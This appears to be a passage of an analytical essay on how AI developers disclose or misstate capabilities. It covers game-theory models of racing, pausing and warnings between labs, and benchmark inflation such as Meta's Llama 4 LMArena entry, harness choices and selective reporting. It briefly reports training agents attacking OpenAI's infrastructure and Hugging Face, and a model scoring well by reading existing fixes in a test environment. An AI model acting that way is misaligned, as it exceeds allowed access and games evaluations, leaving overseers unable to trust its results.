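The states in this model either can or cannot see each other's capabilities, and they have no way to disclose, conceal or exaggerate them. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure and spying to later research. Their results therefore show how states behave once they know each other's capabilities, but not whether states would report those capabilities truthfully.

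The same arithmetic suggests that a state could gain by exaggerating its capabilities if its rival believed it. Suppose two states have equal capabilities, infinite decisiveness and enmity of 0.9. If both know the truth, they choose no safety and each receives nothing. If state A persuaded state B that A was 0.9 ahead, B would choose a safety level of 0.1, as a laggard does. A could then win with a level just below that, for a payoff of about 0.1.

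Suppose A persuaded B that A was 0.9 behind. B would feel safe enough to take no risks, so A could overtake it with a safety level just below 1 and receive almost the whole prize. Pretending to be weak is worth about ten times as much to A here as pretending to be strong, and either lie would make a disaster less likely than telling the truth would.

B has no reason to believe either claim, since A would make the same claim regardless of its true strength. Still, the example weakens the assumption that closely matched developers will mainly exaggerate their capabilities. They may want to impress investors, but they may benefit more if a rival underestimates them than if it fears them.

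### Stopping when the rival may not

The states in Emery-Xu's model choose a safety level once and cannot react to each other, whereas AI developers can watch their rivals and change course. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well but thought it would be very hard to enforce.

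Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and model the problem behind it. In their model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop permanently. Progress raises a firm's own profits and lowers its rival's. While either firm is still developing the technology, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

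If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race cannot go on forever once the danger is high enough. At some point, the proportional gain in profit from developing further no longer exceeds the rate of disaster, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. Either firm can then stop, knowing the other will see this and stop too. In this model, the firms are exactly level until then, so near parity does not prevent them from stopping.

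Slow monitoring makes restraint less certain. A firm that stops first falls behind until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If firms take long enough to notice that a rival has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and it is certain to end in disaster. Equilibria in which both firms stop still exist, so slow monitoring alone does not make disaster inevitable.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if the unit of time is taken to be a year, a firm's development raises its own profit at a rate of 50% a year and lowers its rival's at 25% a year. The firms discount future profits at 10% a year, and a race at full speed leads to disaster after one year on average. For a firm whose current profit is 1 a year, the present value of its expected profits is 10 if both firms stop now, about 1.2 if both race forever, and 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does.

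In this example, a firm loses little by stopping first compared with what it gains if its rival follows. Endless racing is therefore an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 years, on average, to learn that its rival has stopped. If the technology were less dangerous, firms would have to learn this sooner to rule out endless racing. But when disaster is this close, even very poor monitoring should be enough for two firms that trust each other to stop.

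Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops, whatever its rival does. Each firm knows its own type and has only a belief about the other's. If news of a stop takes two years on average, their formulas give the following results for the same example:

- If a firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop, nobody ever stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
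- Between about 9% and 17%, there is one equilibrium in which willing firms stop immediately and another in which they race forever.
- Above about 17%, two willing firms are unlikely to race forever. If each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is willing, the probability that they do is at most 4.4%.

These thresholds are low because racing is so dangerous in the example. They still matter if leaders have ruled out a rival stopping. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported.

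When trust is low, better monitoring can keep firms from stopping the race. Suppose each firm sees about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news that a rival has stopped takes more than about 28 months on average to arrive, the firms can still agree to stop together, because waiting for proof would mean racing for a long time. If it takes between about 7 and 28 months, waiting for proof becomes more attractive than stopping on the agreed date, so each firm waits for the other and neither ever stops. If it takes less than 7 months, a firm can profitably stop first, since a willing rival will soon follow.

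Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark read this work as a case for sharing information and checking it, as in nuclear arms control. In *Import AI 468*, he called for tools to verify what companies report about their development and whether they have slowed down. The model supports this if verification is fast enough, but a modest improvement could remove the only equilibrium in which two distrustful firms stop.

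Here the firms doubt each other's willingness to stop. Hassabis and Amodei's answers may have been sincere, but they weren't binding, and a developer that would never stop would have reason to give the same answers because it also gains if its rivals stop.

### Hidden progress during a slowdown

In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to slow down enough for safety research to catch up, and Hassabis, Altman and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms could keep to such a slowdown without a government to enforce it. In their model, the firms can change speed whenever they like. Safety research advances at a fixed rate that is slower than the firms' top speed, and disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research.

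Fudenberg and Koh call it pacing when both firms advance exactly as fast as safety research. If the risk from going faster is low, pacing cannot last, because each firm does better by racing no matter what its rival does. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing and racing are both equilibria. When the risk is high enough, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing at all times is not.

They then add a lag between when a firm develops a model internally and when it deploys the model and its rival learns of it. The firms develop slowly until one sees the other break the arrangement, and then both race. A firm that breaks it can develop at full speed for the whole lag before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but the cheat keeps its lead. A longer lag allows a larger lead, which makes cheating more tempting.

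Suppose full-speed development raises a firm's profit at a rate of 50% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 25% a year. Suppose also that safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, that firms discount the future at 30% a year, and that the risk of disaster is constant whenever the technology is ahead of safety research. The model's equations then give a limit on the lag for each level of risk.

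| Annual rate of disaster when ahead of safety research | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 12.5% | None |
| 13% | About 3 months |
| 15% | About 14 months |
| 20% | About 4½ years |
| 25% or more | Any lag |

When the firms see only a moderate danger, a few months of secrecy can determine whether a slowdown holds. Developers sometimes use models internally without releasing them, as Anthropic did with Model 2, so a rival that looks only at released products may not know that a slowdown has ended. Fudenberg and Koh argue that both firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, and suggest that an evaluator such as METR could work inside the companies to shorten the delay before each firm learns of the other's progress.

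A developer that broke an agreed slowdown would want to look weaker than it was. It could do this without saying anything false, by holding back its best model or making little effort to draw out the model's full abilities in tests. An arrangement that rewards restraint therefore makes understatement more attractive, whereas at product launches people usually suspect developers of overstatement.

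The model treats a hidden system as harmless until the firm deploys it. This assumption is doubtful for AI agents. Clark recounts how agents that OpenAI was still training attacked the company's own infrastructure and then Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If internal systems can already do damage, a lag hides some of the danger as well as the firm's lead, so rivals may underestimate the risk they all face.

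### Warnings that a rival distrusts

A developer may also learn before anyone else that a new kind of system is dangerous. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, comes closest to addressing misreporting between AI developers. It models two competing labs, each with its own private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other lab the evidence from its detection system.

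A lab that receives a warning from a rival has to consider why the rival is sharing its evidence. If the lab responds by spending six months on safety, the rival may use that time to pull ahead. The lab may therefore be unable to tell a true warning from an exaggerated one. Altman voiced this suspicion publicly when he complained about the Mythos announcement.

A lab that suspects its rival of exaggerating may ignore a true warning. Suppose lab B thinks there is a 20% chance that a training method is dangerous, and will fund a safety project only if that chance rises above 50%. Lab A always sends a warning if it finds a danger. If it finds none, it still sends a warning half the time. After a warning, B should put the chance of danger at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. This is below 50%, so B doesn't fund the project, even when A's warning is true.

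*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* finds that a sender can undermine trust in shared evidence without inventing any, by disclosing results selectively to make a warning look more severe. For example, the sender could run 20 tests and share only the three most alarming results.

The labs may also fail to act on warnings they believe. In the model, labs require too high a level of risk before they act because they fear losing their place in the race, so even compelling warnings fail to bring about joint action. The abstract calls this a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis is a system's tendency to stay as it is after conditions change.

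A warning is most credible when the rival will soon be able to verify the evidence itself, probably in part because a lab gains little from an exaggeration that its rival will soon expose. Suppose B will be able to repeat A's tests within weeks, and this reduces the chance of an exaggerated warning from 50% to 10%. B should then put the chance of danger at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 71%, and start the safety project without waiting to run the tests.

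Such a rival will usually be near parity, where developers can check each other most easily. But the sooner B can find the danger without help, the less time A's warning saves B. Warnings would be most valuable to developers that are about to reach a dangerous capability but cannot test for it, and those developers have the most reason to doubt the warnings.

Belief alone may not slow the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence in which the winner takes nearly everything. In this model, even a real but limited disaster would do little to slow the race, and could sometimes speed it up, unless it led to a change in the players' payoffs. Governments could change the payoffs by, for example, holding developers liable for damage or requiring the winner to share its gains.

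### What the rivals can still choose

Suppose two developers let inspectors compare their best unreleased models and learn that the models are equally capable. If each has already committed to a launch and only has to decide how much to test first, their situation is close to Emery-Xu's race. Each now knows that a week's delay could put it in second place. If decisiveness and enmity are high, both will test less than they would have without knowing this.

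An inspection showing that two developers are evenly matched could help them if they still have months of development ahead, because neither can expect an easy victory and each can check unusual claims about danger against its own work. But the inspection shows only their strength. By Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, each also needs some confidence that the other is willing to stop and a quick way to find out whether it has.

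Publishing research would affect a race differently from publishing test scores, because rivals can use the methods. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of catastrophe. In an illustrative calibration, three racing labs get through the period of fastest AI progress in 18 months, and a common rule on research would extend it to 69 months. If every lab published its capability findings at once, the labs would slow to the coordinated pace without such a rule, since none of them could get ahead. Gan calls this the ideal form of open source. It requires every lab to take part, because a lab that published alone would give away its lead. Gan also finds that restraint by a single lab achieves much less than a common rule.

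Developers that want to slow down together might do better to disclose less about their strength and more about their conduct. An evaluator with access to every company could report whether any of them had exceeded an agreed limit, without saying who was ahead or by how much. Each developer would then learn quickly if a rival broke the agreement, but would not learn that the race was close enough to win by skimping on safety.

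## How developers turn test runs into published scores

Outsiders can rarely inspect a developer's models before launch, so they judge its strength largely from the scores it publishes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page that introduced its new flagship model in September 2026, has tables with 40 rows of results. For each row, someone had to decide which version of the model to test, what software to run it in, how many attempts to allow and which rivals to list beside it. These choices can raise a score or widen a lead over a rival without anyone reporting a false number. Most of them also have a legitimate reason, so a flattering score does not by itself show that the developer meant to mislead.

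### The version that takes the test

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. Meta's launch post gave Maverick a score of 1417 on LMArena, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them. Maverick's rating put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

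Meta earned this rating with "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version it had tuned for conversation, rather than the model it had released. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* notes that Meta openly labelled the entry experimental, but many users assumed it matched the public release.

LMArena responded within days. It complained that Meta had not interpreted the rules as LMArena expected developers to, and had not made clear enough that the entry was customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced by the programmer Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests and changed its rules.

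Those contests showed that voters had liked the experimental version's long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). When LMArena adjusted its ratings for length and formatting, that version dropped from second place to fifth. LMArena then tested the version Meta had released, which ranked 32nd by 12 April. The Decoder cautions that score differences between models are often marginal, so a fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality. Some of Anthropic's most widely used models also ranked below older and less popular ones.

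AI News quotes a Meta spokesperson telling TechCrunch that the entry was "a chat optimized version we experimented with". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained its models on the test questions. He attributed the uneven quality users were seeing to outside services that had not finished setting up the models. In these statements, neither the spokesperson nor Al-Dahle disputed that Meta had advertised the rating of one model while releasing another.

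In January 2026, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks "to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. His admission widened the charge beyond one leaderboard. LeCun said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

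LeCun was senior enough to know what colleagues were saying, but The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports two reasons for caution. He had recently said that he had almost no involvement with Meta's language models after the first Llama. He was also leaving to found a rival company, having publicly disagreed with Meta's new AI staff about whether such models had a future.

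### Choosing the best of several versions

Maverick's experimental version was one of many Meta models on LMArena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 private ones in March 2025 alone by collecting random contests from the site. It found another 16 on the site's image leaderboard. Google had 10 private models on the main leaderboard between January and March, and academic labs had none. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

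Testing many versions raises the best score even if all of them are equally good. Suppose each of *N* versions has the same true score, μ, and luck moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of σ. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the *N* scores will on average be

μ + *c*σ,

where *c* depends only on *N*. It is 0.56 for 2 versions, 1.16 for 5, 1.54 for 10 and 2.00 for 27.

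Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model on a 500-question benchmark, and each version has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above 60%, or about 63.4%. If the developer tested the top-scoring version again, it would score 60% on average, because it is no better than the others.

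Luck usually matters less than this, because a model gets some questions right every time and others never. If each version always solves 40% of the questions, never solves 20%, and solves the rest half the time, its true score is still 60%, but the standard deviation falls to 1.4 points. The best of ten then averages 62.2%, which is enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models.

The researchers tried this on LMArena itself by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other developers' models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and two identical copies would typically differ by about 12 points. The best of 27 identical copies would be rated about 22 points too high.

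A developer's versions do differ in practice, so part of the winner's advantage is real. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097. If real differences between versions were as large as the errors, with a standard deviation of 11 points each, the best of 27 would look about 31 points better than the average version. Half of that lead would be real, and customers would benefit from it if the developer released the winning version. The audit's own simulation also let true ability vary, but its figures conflict. The summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20.

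LMArena called the researchers' framing misleading. It replied on X that it publishes a score only for the model that a developer releases, a policy designed to stop developers from simply reporting their highest test score. This is a good answer to part of the criticism, because the half of the winner's lead that came from luck should mostly disappear if LMArena calculates the public rating from new votes. But the policy had not always held, since Maverick's published rating had belonged to a model that Meta did not release.

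Each private entry also collects questions from the site's users, which the developer can use to train later models. In an experiment, the researchers increased the share of LMArena data in a model's final training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test whose results closely follow the leaderboard's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. A model trained this way has improved at what the leaderboard measures, but readers who treat its rating as a sign of general ability will overestimate that ability.

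A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each question. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, four attempts would have raised its score to about 96%, so it must have kept failing many of the same tasks. A four-attempt score is fair where a user can easily recognise the successful attempt, as with code that has to pass a test, but it would be misleading beside a rival's single-attempt score. OpenAI used the single-attempt figures in its table.

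### What the harness adds

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on it by up to 11 points and the score of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. The harness gives a model its tools and instructions, which helps explain the size of the effect. Epoch AI also varied the prompt and the randomness of the answers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions that requires no tools. One model's average ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance.

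SWE-bench Verified is now dated. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called it increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen its problems or solutions during training. But the harness has had an even larger effect on a newer benchmark.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. A model must discover the rules by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. The foundation behind the test ran Astra in two harnesses, each at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

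| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider-specific harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored higher in the provider-specific harness than at maximum effort in the standard one. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

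The difference comes from memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on the games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used "compaction", which summarises a long history instead of deleting parts of it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

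ARC Prize defends the standard harness on the grounds that it gives every company's model the same minimal interface and leaves each model to decide what to write down and remember. ARC Prize believes an artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. OpenAI argues that the standard harness handicaps a model in a way OpenAI's customers never experience. The company trains its models to use their past reasoning, and it has both settings on in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool.

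Each harness therefore has a reasonable use. Someone who wants to compare models under equal conditions needs the standard one. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the same choice for a coding test, with every model run in one uniform harness. Someone who wants to know what a customer, or an attacker, could accomplish with Astra needs the harness in which it performs best. Epoch AI makes a similar distinction but adds that a developer who customises the harness for each model may end up fitting it to the test. OpenAI wrote that its two changes did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, and they are ordinary features that any programmer can use.

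Neither argument justifies comparing one model's score in a helpful harness with another's in the standard one. OpenAI did this in a table that listed Astra's 99.9% in a helpful harness beside standard-harness scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison with Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%, still an enormous improvement.

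The lead over Opus 5 is less secure. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 completed every level in Strands' own harness. Strands was advertising its product, and scores on the public and semi-private games are not interchangeable. But The Next Web reports that Nvidia also built a harness in which Opus 5 completed every level. The two models may perform about equally on this test when both have a good harness.

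OpenAI also chose the most favourable effort setting. According to a note under its tables, each score is the "maximum at any effort". Astra's 99.9% came from the high setting, while the extra-high and maximum settings scored 98.4% and 98.6%. More effort would not normally make a model worse, so the extra point is probably luck, which choosing the best of several runs tends to pick up. This hardly matters near the top of the scale, but it could decide the order on a test where rivals are two points apart.

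### Which questions and answers count

Developers sometimes leave out questions. When OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems because of infrastructure difficulties, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a model solved 334 of those 477, or 70%. Its score on the full set would be 66.8% if it failed all the missing problems and 71.4% if it solved them all, so leaving out the 23 problems could raise its score by at most about three points. Epoch AI's own evaluation, described in *SWE-bench Verified*, uses only the 484 problems that work on its systems, so an incomplete set is not suspicious in itself.

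The rule for marking answers can have a larger effect. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, at first marked some of the Llama 4 models' multiple-choice answers wrong because of how they were phrased. After it began to accept the wording "The best answer is A", Llama 4 Scout's score on its overall index rose from 36 to 43, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 49 to 50. A developer that found such a problem in its own results would fix it, but might never look for it in a rival's.

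Some errors inflate a score before anyone decides how to report it. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model that beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The test environment apparently contained each software project's full history, including changes made after the bug appeared. The model read the existing solutions there instead of writing its own. Its result had attracted wide attention before an outside developer discovered the mistake.

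### Benchmarks, rivals and charts

Developers also decide which tests to publicize. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, studied these decisions at 11 companies and institutes, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They chose developers whose models did well on LMArena and appeared among the notable models in Stanford's annual AI report. They recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned in the main announcements of 139 model releases in 2025, counting minor variants of a test as one benchmark. They excluded technical documents because they were studying what developers tell the general public.

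The announcements mentioned 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, was the most popular and appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, while the fifteenth most popular appeared in only 16%. Developers also disagreed about what the tests measure. LiveCodeBench was designed to test programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. Others offered it as evidence of reasoning or "cost-efficient intelligence".

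Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in these announcements work mainly as "flexible narrative devices". Their counts support a more limited claim, that readers can seldom compare two developers on the same tests. The researchers could not see which results developers had left out. Their sample also includes models that produce images, sound or video, which need their own tests, and 28.1% of the benchmarks were published in 2025, so developers had had little time to adopt many of them. Still, fragmentation on this scale makes it easy for a developer to select favorable results. Suppose two equally good models take the same 20 tests and each wins 10 by luck. If each developer announces only its own 10 wins, both models will seem to be ahead even though every published score is true.

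Developers may keep citing a test despite evidence that it is flawed. In a July 2025 review, the research organisation FutureHouse found published evidence that directly contradicted about 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. More than 60% of the announcements that mentioned the exam that year came after the review.

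OpenAI published some of the results on which Astra trailed a competitor. Its tables show Astra behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, by 57.2% to 65.0%, and on Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index, by 61.2 to 65.7. On that index, Astra was also practically level with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. But OpenAI opened the page by calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", and someone who read only the opening would not learn that an independent index ranked another model higher on intelligence.

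In 23 of the 40 rows, OpenAI gave no score for Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's latest model. Some of these gaps exist because OpenAI invented several of the tests and had not run them on every rival. Others are harder to judge. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, OpenAI listed 72.6% for Astra and 70.2% for Opus 5 but left Fable 5.1 blank, although Anthropic had published a score of 77.9% for it. OpenAI explained in a footnote that it used Claude scores from the official settings, not from the modified tasks and grading in Anthropic's own document. That is a sound reason to leave out 77.9%, but the row still omitted the strongest competitor.

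A developer can also understate a rival's capabilities unintentionally. Many companies rent out access to models whose weights are public, and some run them badly, cutting off answers or returning errors. When Epoch AI tested the Chinese model GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, it scored around 80% on some and below 40% on others. A developer that used one of the low-scoring hosts would honestly report about half the score the model can achieve.

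The developer's last choice is how to present the scores. Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of working through typed commands, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. On a bar chart that starts at zero, Astra's bar would be about 4% taller than Fable's. If the axis started at 55%, it would be more than three and a half times as tall. Reporting errors instead of successes can also make a difference look larger. OpenAI's GPQA Diamond results rose from 94.6% for Sol to 96.0% for Astra, a gain of 1.4 percentage points, but the company could also say that Astra made about a quarter fewer errors.

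### Intent and loose practice

On the day of Astra's launch, OpenAI published the announcement, withdrew it and republished it with different numbers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found two changes that favoured Astra. Astra's reported hallucination rate, how often it makes things up, fell from 4.2% to 2%, and Fable 5.1's reported score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of very hard mathematics, fell from 87.8% to 78%.

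Other changes did not. OpenAI raised Sol's score on an internal hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%, which reduced Astra's lead, and it raised two Anthropic models' scores on a health test. Many of the edits were also later reversed. The hallucination rate soon returned to 4.2%, and a later version of the page again lists 87.8% and 5.5%.

OpenAI told Forlini that most test results vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised, because the model version, the harness and the grading often change in the last days before a launch. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious, noting that a developer can quickly rerun a test under different conditions to get a better score, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". They also complained that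 OpenAI's technical document did not give the number of questions in its hallucination test.

The edits look more hurried than planned, since they went in both directions and several did not last. But hurried work can still be biased if people check bad results more carefully than good ones. In the earlier example, a model with a true score of 60% takes a 500-question test. Its developer might accept any result above 60%, but suspect a fault whenever the result is lower, rerun the test and publish the second result, whatever it is. The published score would then be about 0.9 points too high on average. The developer would not have lied or even picked the better of two results, and may sincerely believe that it was correcting errors.

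Meta's conduct is harder to explain as carelessness. It tuned a model for human voters, entered it on a leaderboard that runs on human votes, and used the rating to promote a different model. The entry's name included the word "experimental", which is evidence against a plan to hide the substitution completely, and LeCun's account of the motive is second-hand. Even so, Meta chose that version deliberately. The 27 private variants are weaker evidence of intent, because developers normally finish with several candidates and need some way to choose between them.

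OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 comparison falls between these cases. The company had shown in July that two settings could triple a model's score, so by September it knew how much the harness mattered. It disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used its own harness, but not that the other models had used a different one or that Astra scored 62.7% under the same conditions as they did. OpenAI therefore knew that the numbers were not comparable, though this does not prove that it wanted readers to compare them. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness.

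## How published results compare with outside measurements

Outsiders can check many published scores by running the same tests. If their result matches, the published score is probably sound, but a mismatch may come from the model, the harness, chance, or a misleading report. Few people have compared published and outside scores systematically, and the most systematic attempt covers eight models and one test.

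### Eight scores on a science test

Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, with scores from its own runs. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
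| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

The standard error estimates how far luck tends to move a score. Epoch AI divided each gap by the standard error, which for GPT-5 gives (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2 = 0.55. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large 59% of the time. At the usual 5% threshold, a gap is statistically significant if it is at least about two standard errors. None of the eight gaps was close to that size, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

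Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all eight was 0.7 points. Mistral had published no result of its own, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. Without Mistral, six of seven scores were higher, by 1.1 points on average. If errors were equally likely in either direction, at least six of seven scores would be too high about one time in 16. This is weak evidence of a small upward bias, which honest developers could produce by using prompts that suit their own models.

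The test would also miss much larger inflation. Anthropic could have published an Opus 4.1 score 6 points above Epoch AI's and still passed. If OpenAI had added 3 points to an honest GPT-5 score, the test would have detected it only about 28% of the time.

Errors of that size matter at the top of the table, where the published scores of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were within 2 points of each other. Adding 2 points to GPT-5's score would have moved it from third place to first, and the score would still have passed. The three models ranked in the same order in Epoch AI's own runs as in the published scores, so there is no sign that this happened.

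The gaps could be tested more strictly, because Epoch AI's standard errors seem to include random variation from the choice of questions, which cannot explain the gaps. For DeepSeek R1, the error of 3.2 points is what one would expect from drawing 198 questions at random from a large pool: √(0.717 × 0.283 / 198) = 0.032. But a developer that runs the full test uses the same 198 questions as Epoch AI, so an easy set would raise both scores equally. The scores can differ only because of random variation in the answers, which repeated runs reduce, or a difference in method. Such a test might show that Llama 4 Maverick's 2.8-point gap is a real difference, though not necessarily evidence of dishonesty.

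Every developer knows that outsiders will check GPQA Diamond, which is public and easy to run, so honest reporting on it is poor evidence of honest reporting on tests that nobody else can run. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for labelling test results, uses "first-party-only" for a score that only the developer has reported. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra included several tests that the company had invented.

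### Other checks on the same questions

Epoch AI included only one model per developer, which left out a case that would have failed. Anthropic reported a score of 65% for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got 55%, plus or minus 3 points. It attributed the gap to differences in test settings but could not identify them, because testers often don't report the prompt or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

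Google has also reported higher scores than outsiders measured. In *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, a user on the company's developer forum asked how Google had obtained 82.8% and 86.4% for two Gemini models, when the user's own runs and Artificial Analysis's were 3 to 4 points lower. Epoch AI found a gap of only 1.6 points for the second model, so the outside results differed from one another by about as much as they differed from Google's.

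A score can be accurate and still overstate ability if the model has memorised the answers. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) checked for this using GPQA questions that the test's creators had held back, and DeepSeek-V3 did not score much lower on them.

By 2026, the published and independent scores of the leading models on GPQA Diamond were very close. *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from There's AI For That, lists developers' own scores of 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 93.6% for GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis measured 94.1% and 93.5%, according to LabIndex. OpenAI published 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists 96.3% for the model at its best setting. The test has 198 questions, so each is worth about half a point, more than any of these gaps. These models now answer nearly every question correctly, so agreement on GPQA Diamond is weak evidence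 about harder tests, where a developer has more room to inflate a score.

### Accurate scores and a flattering selection

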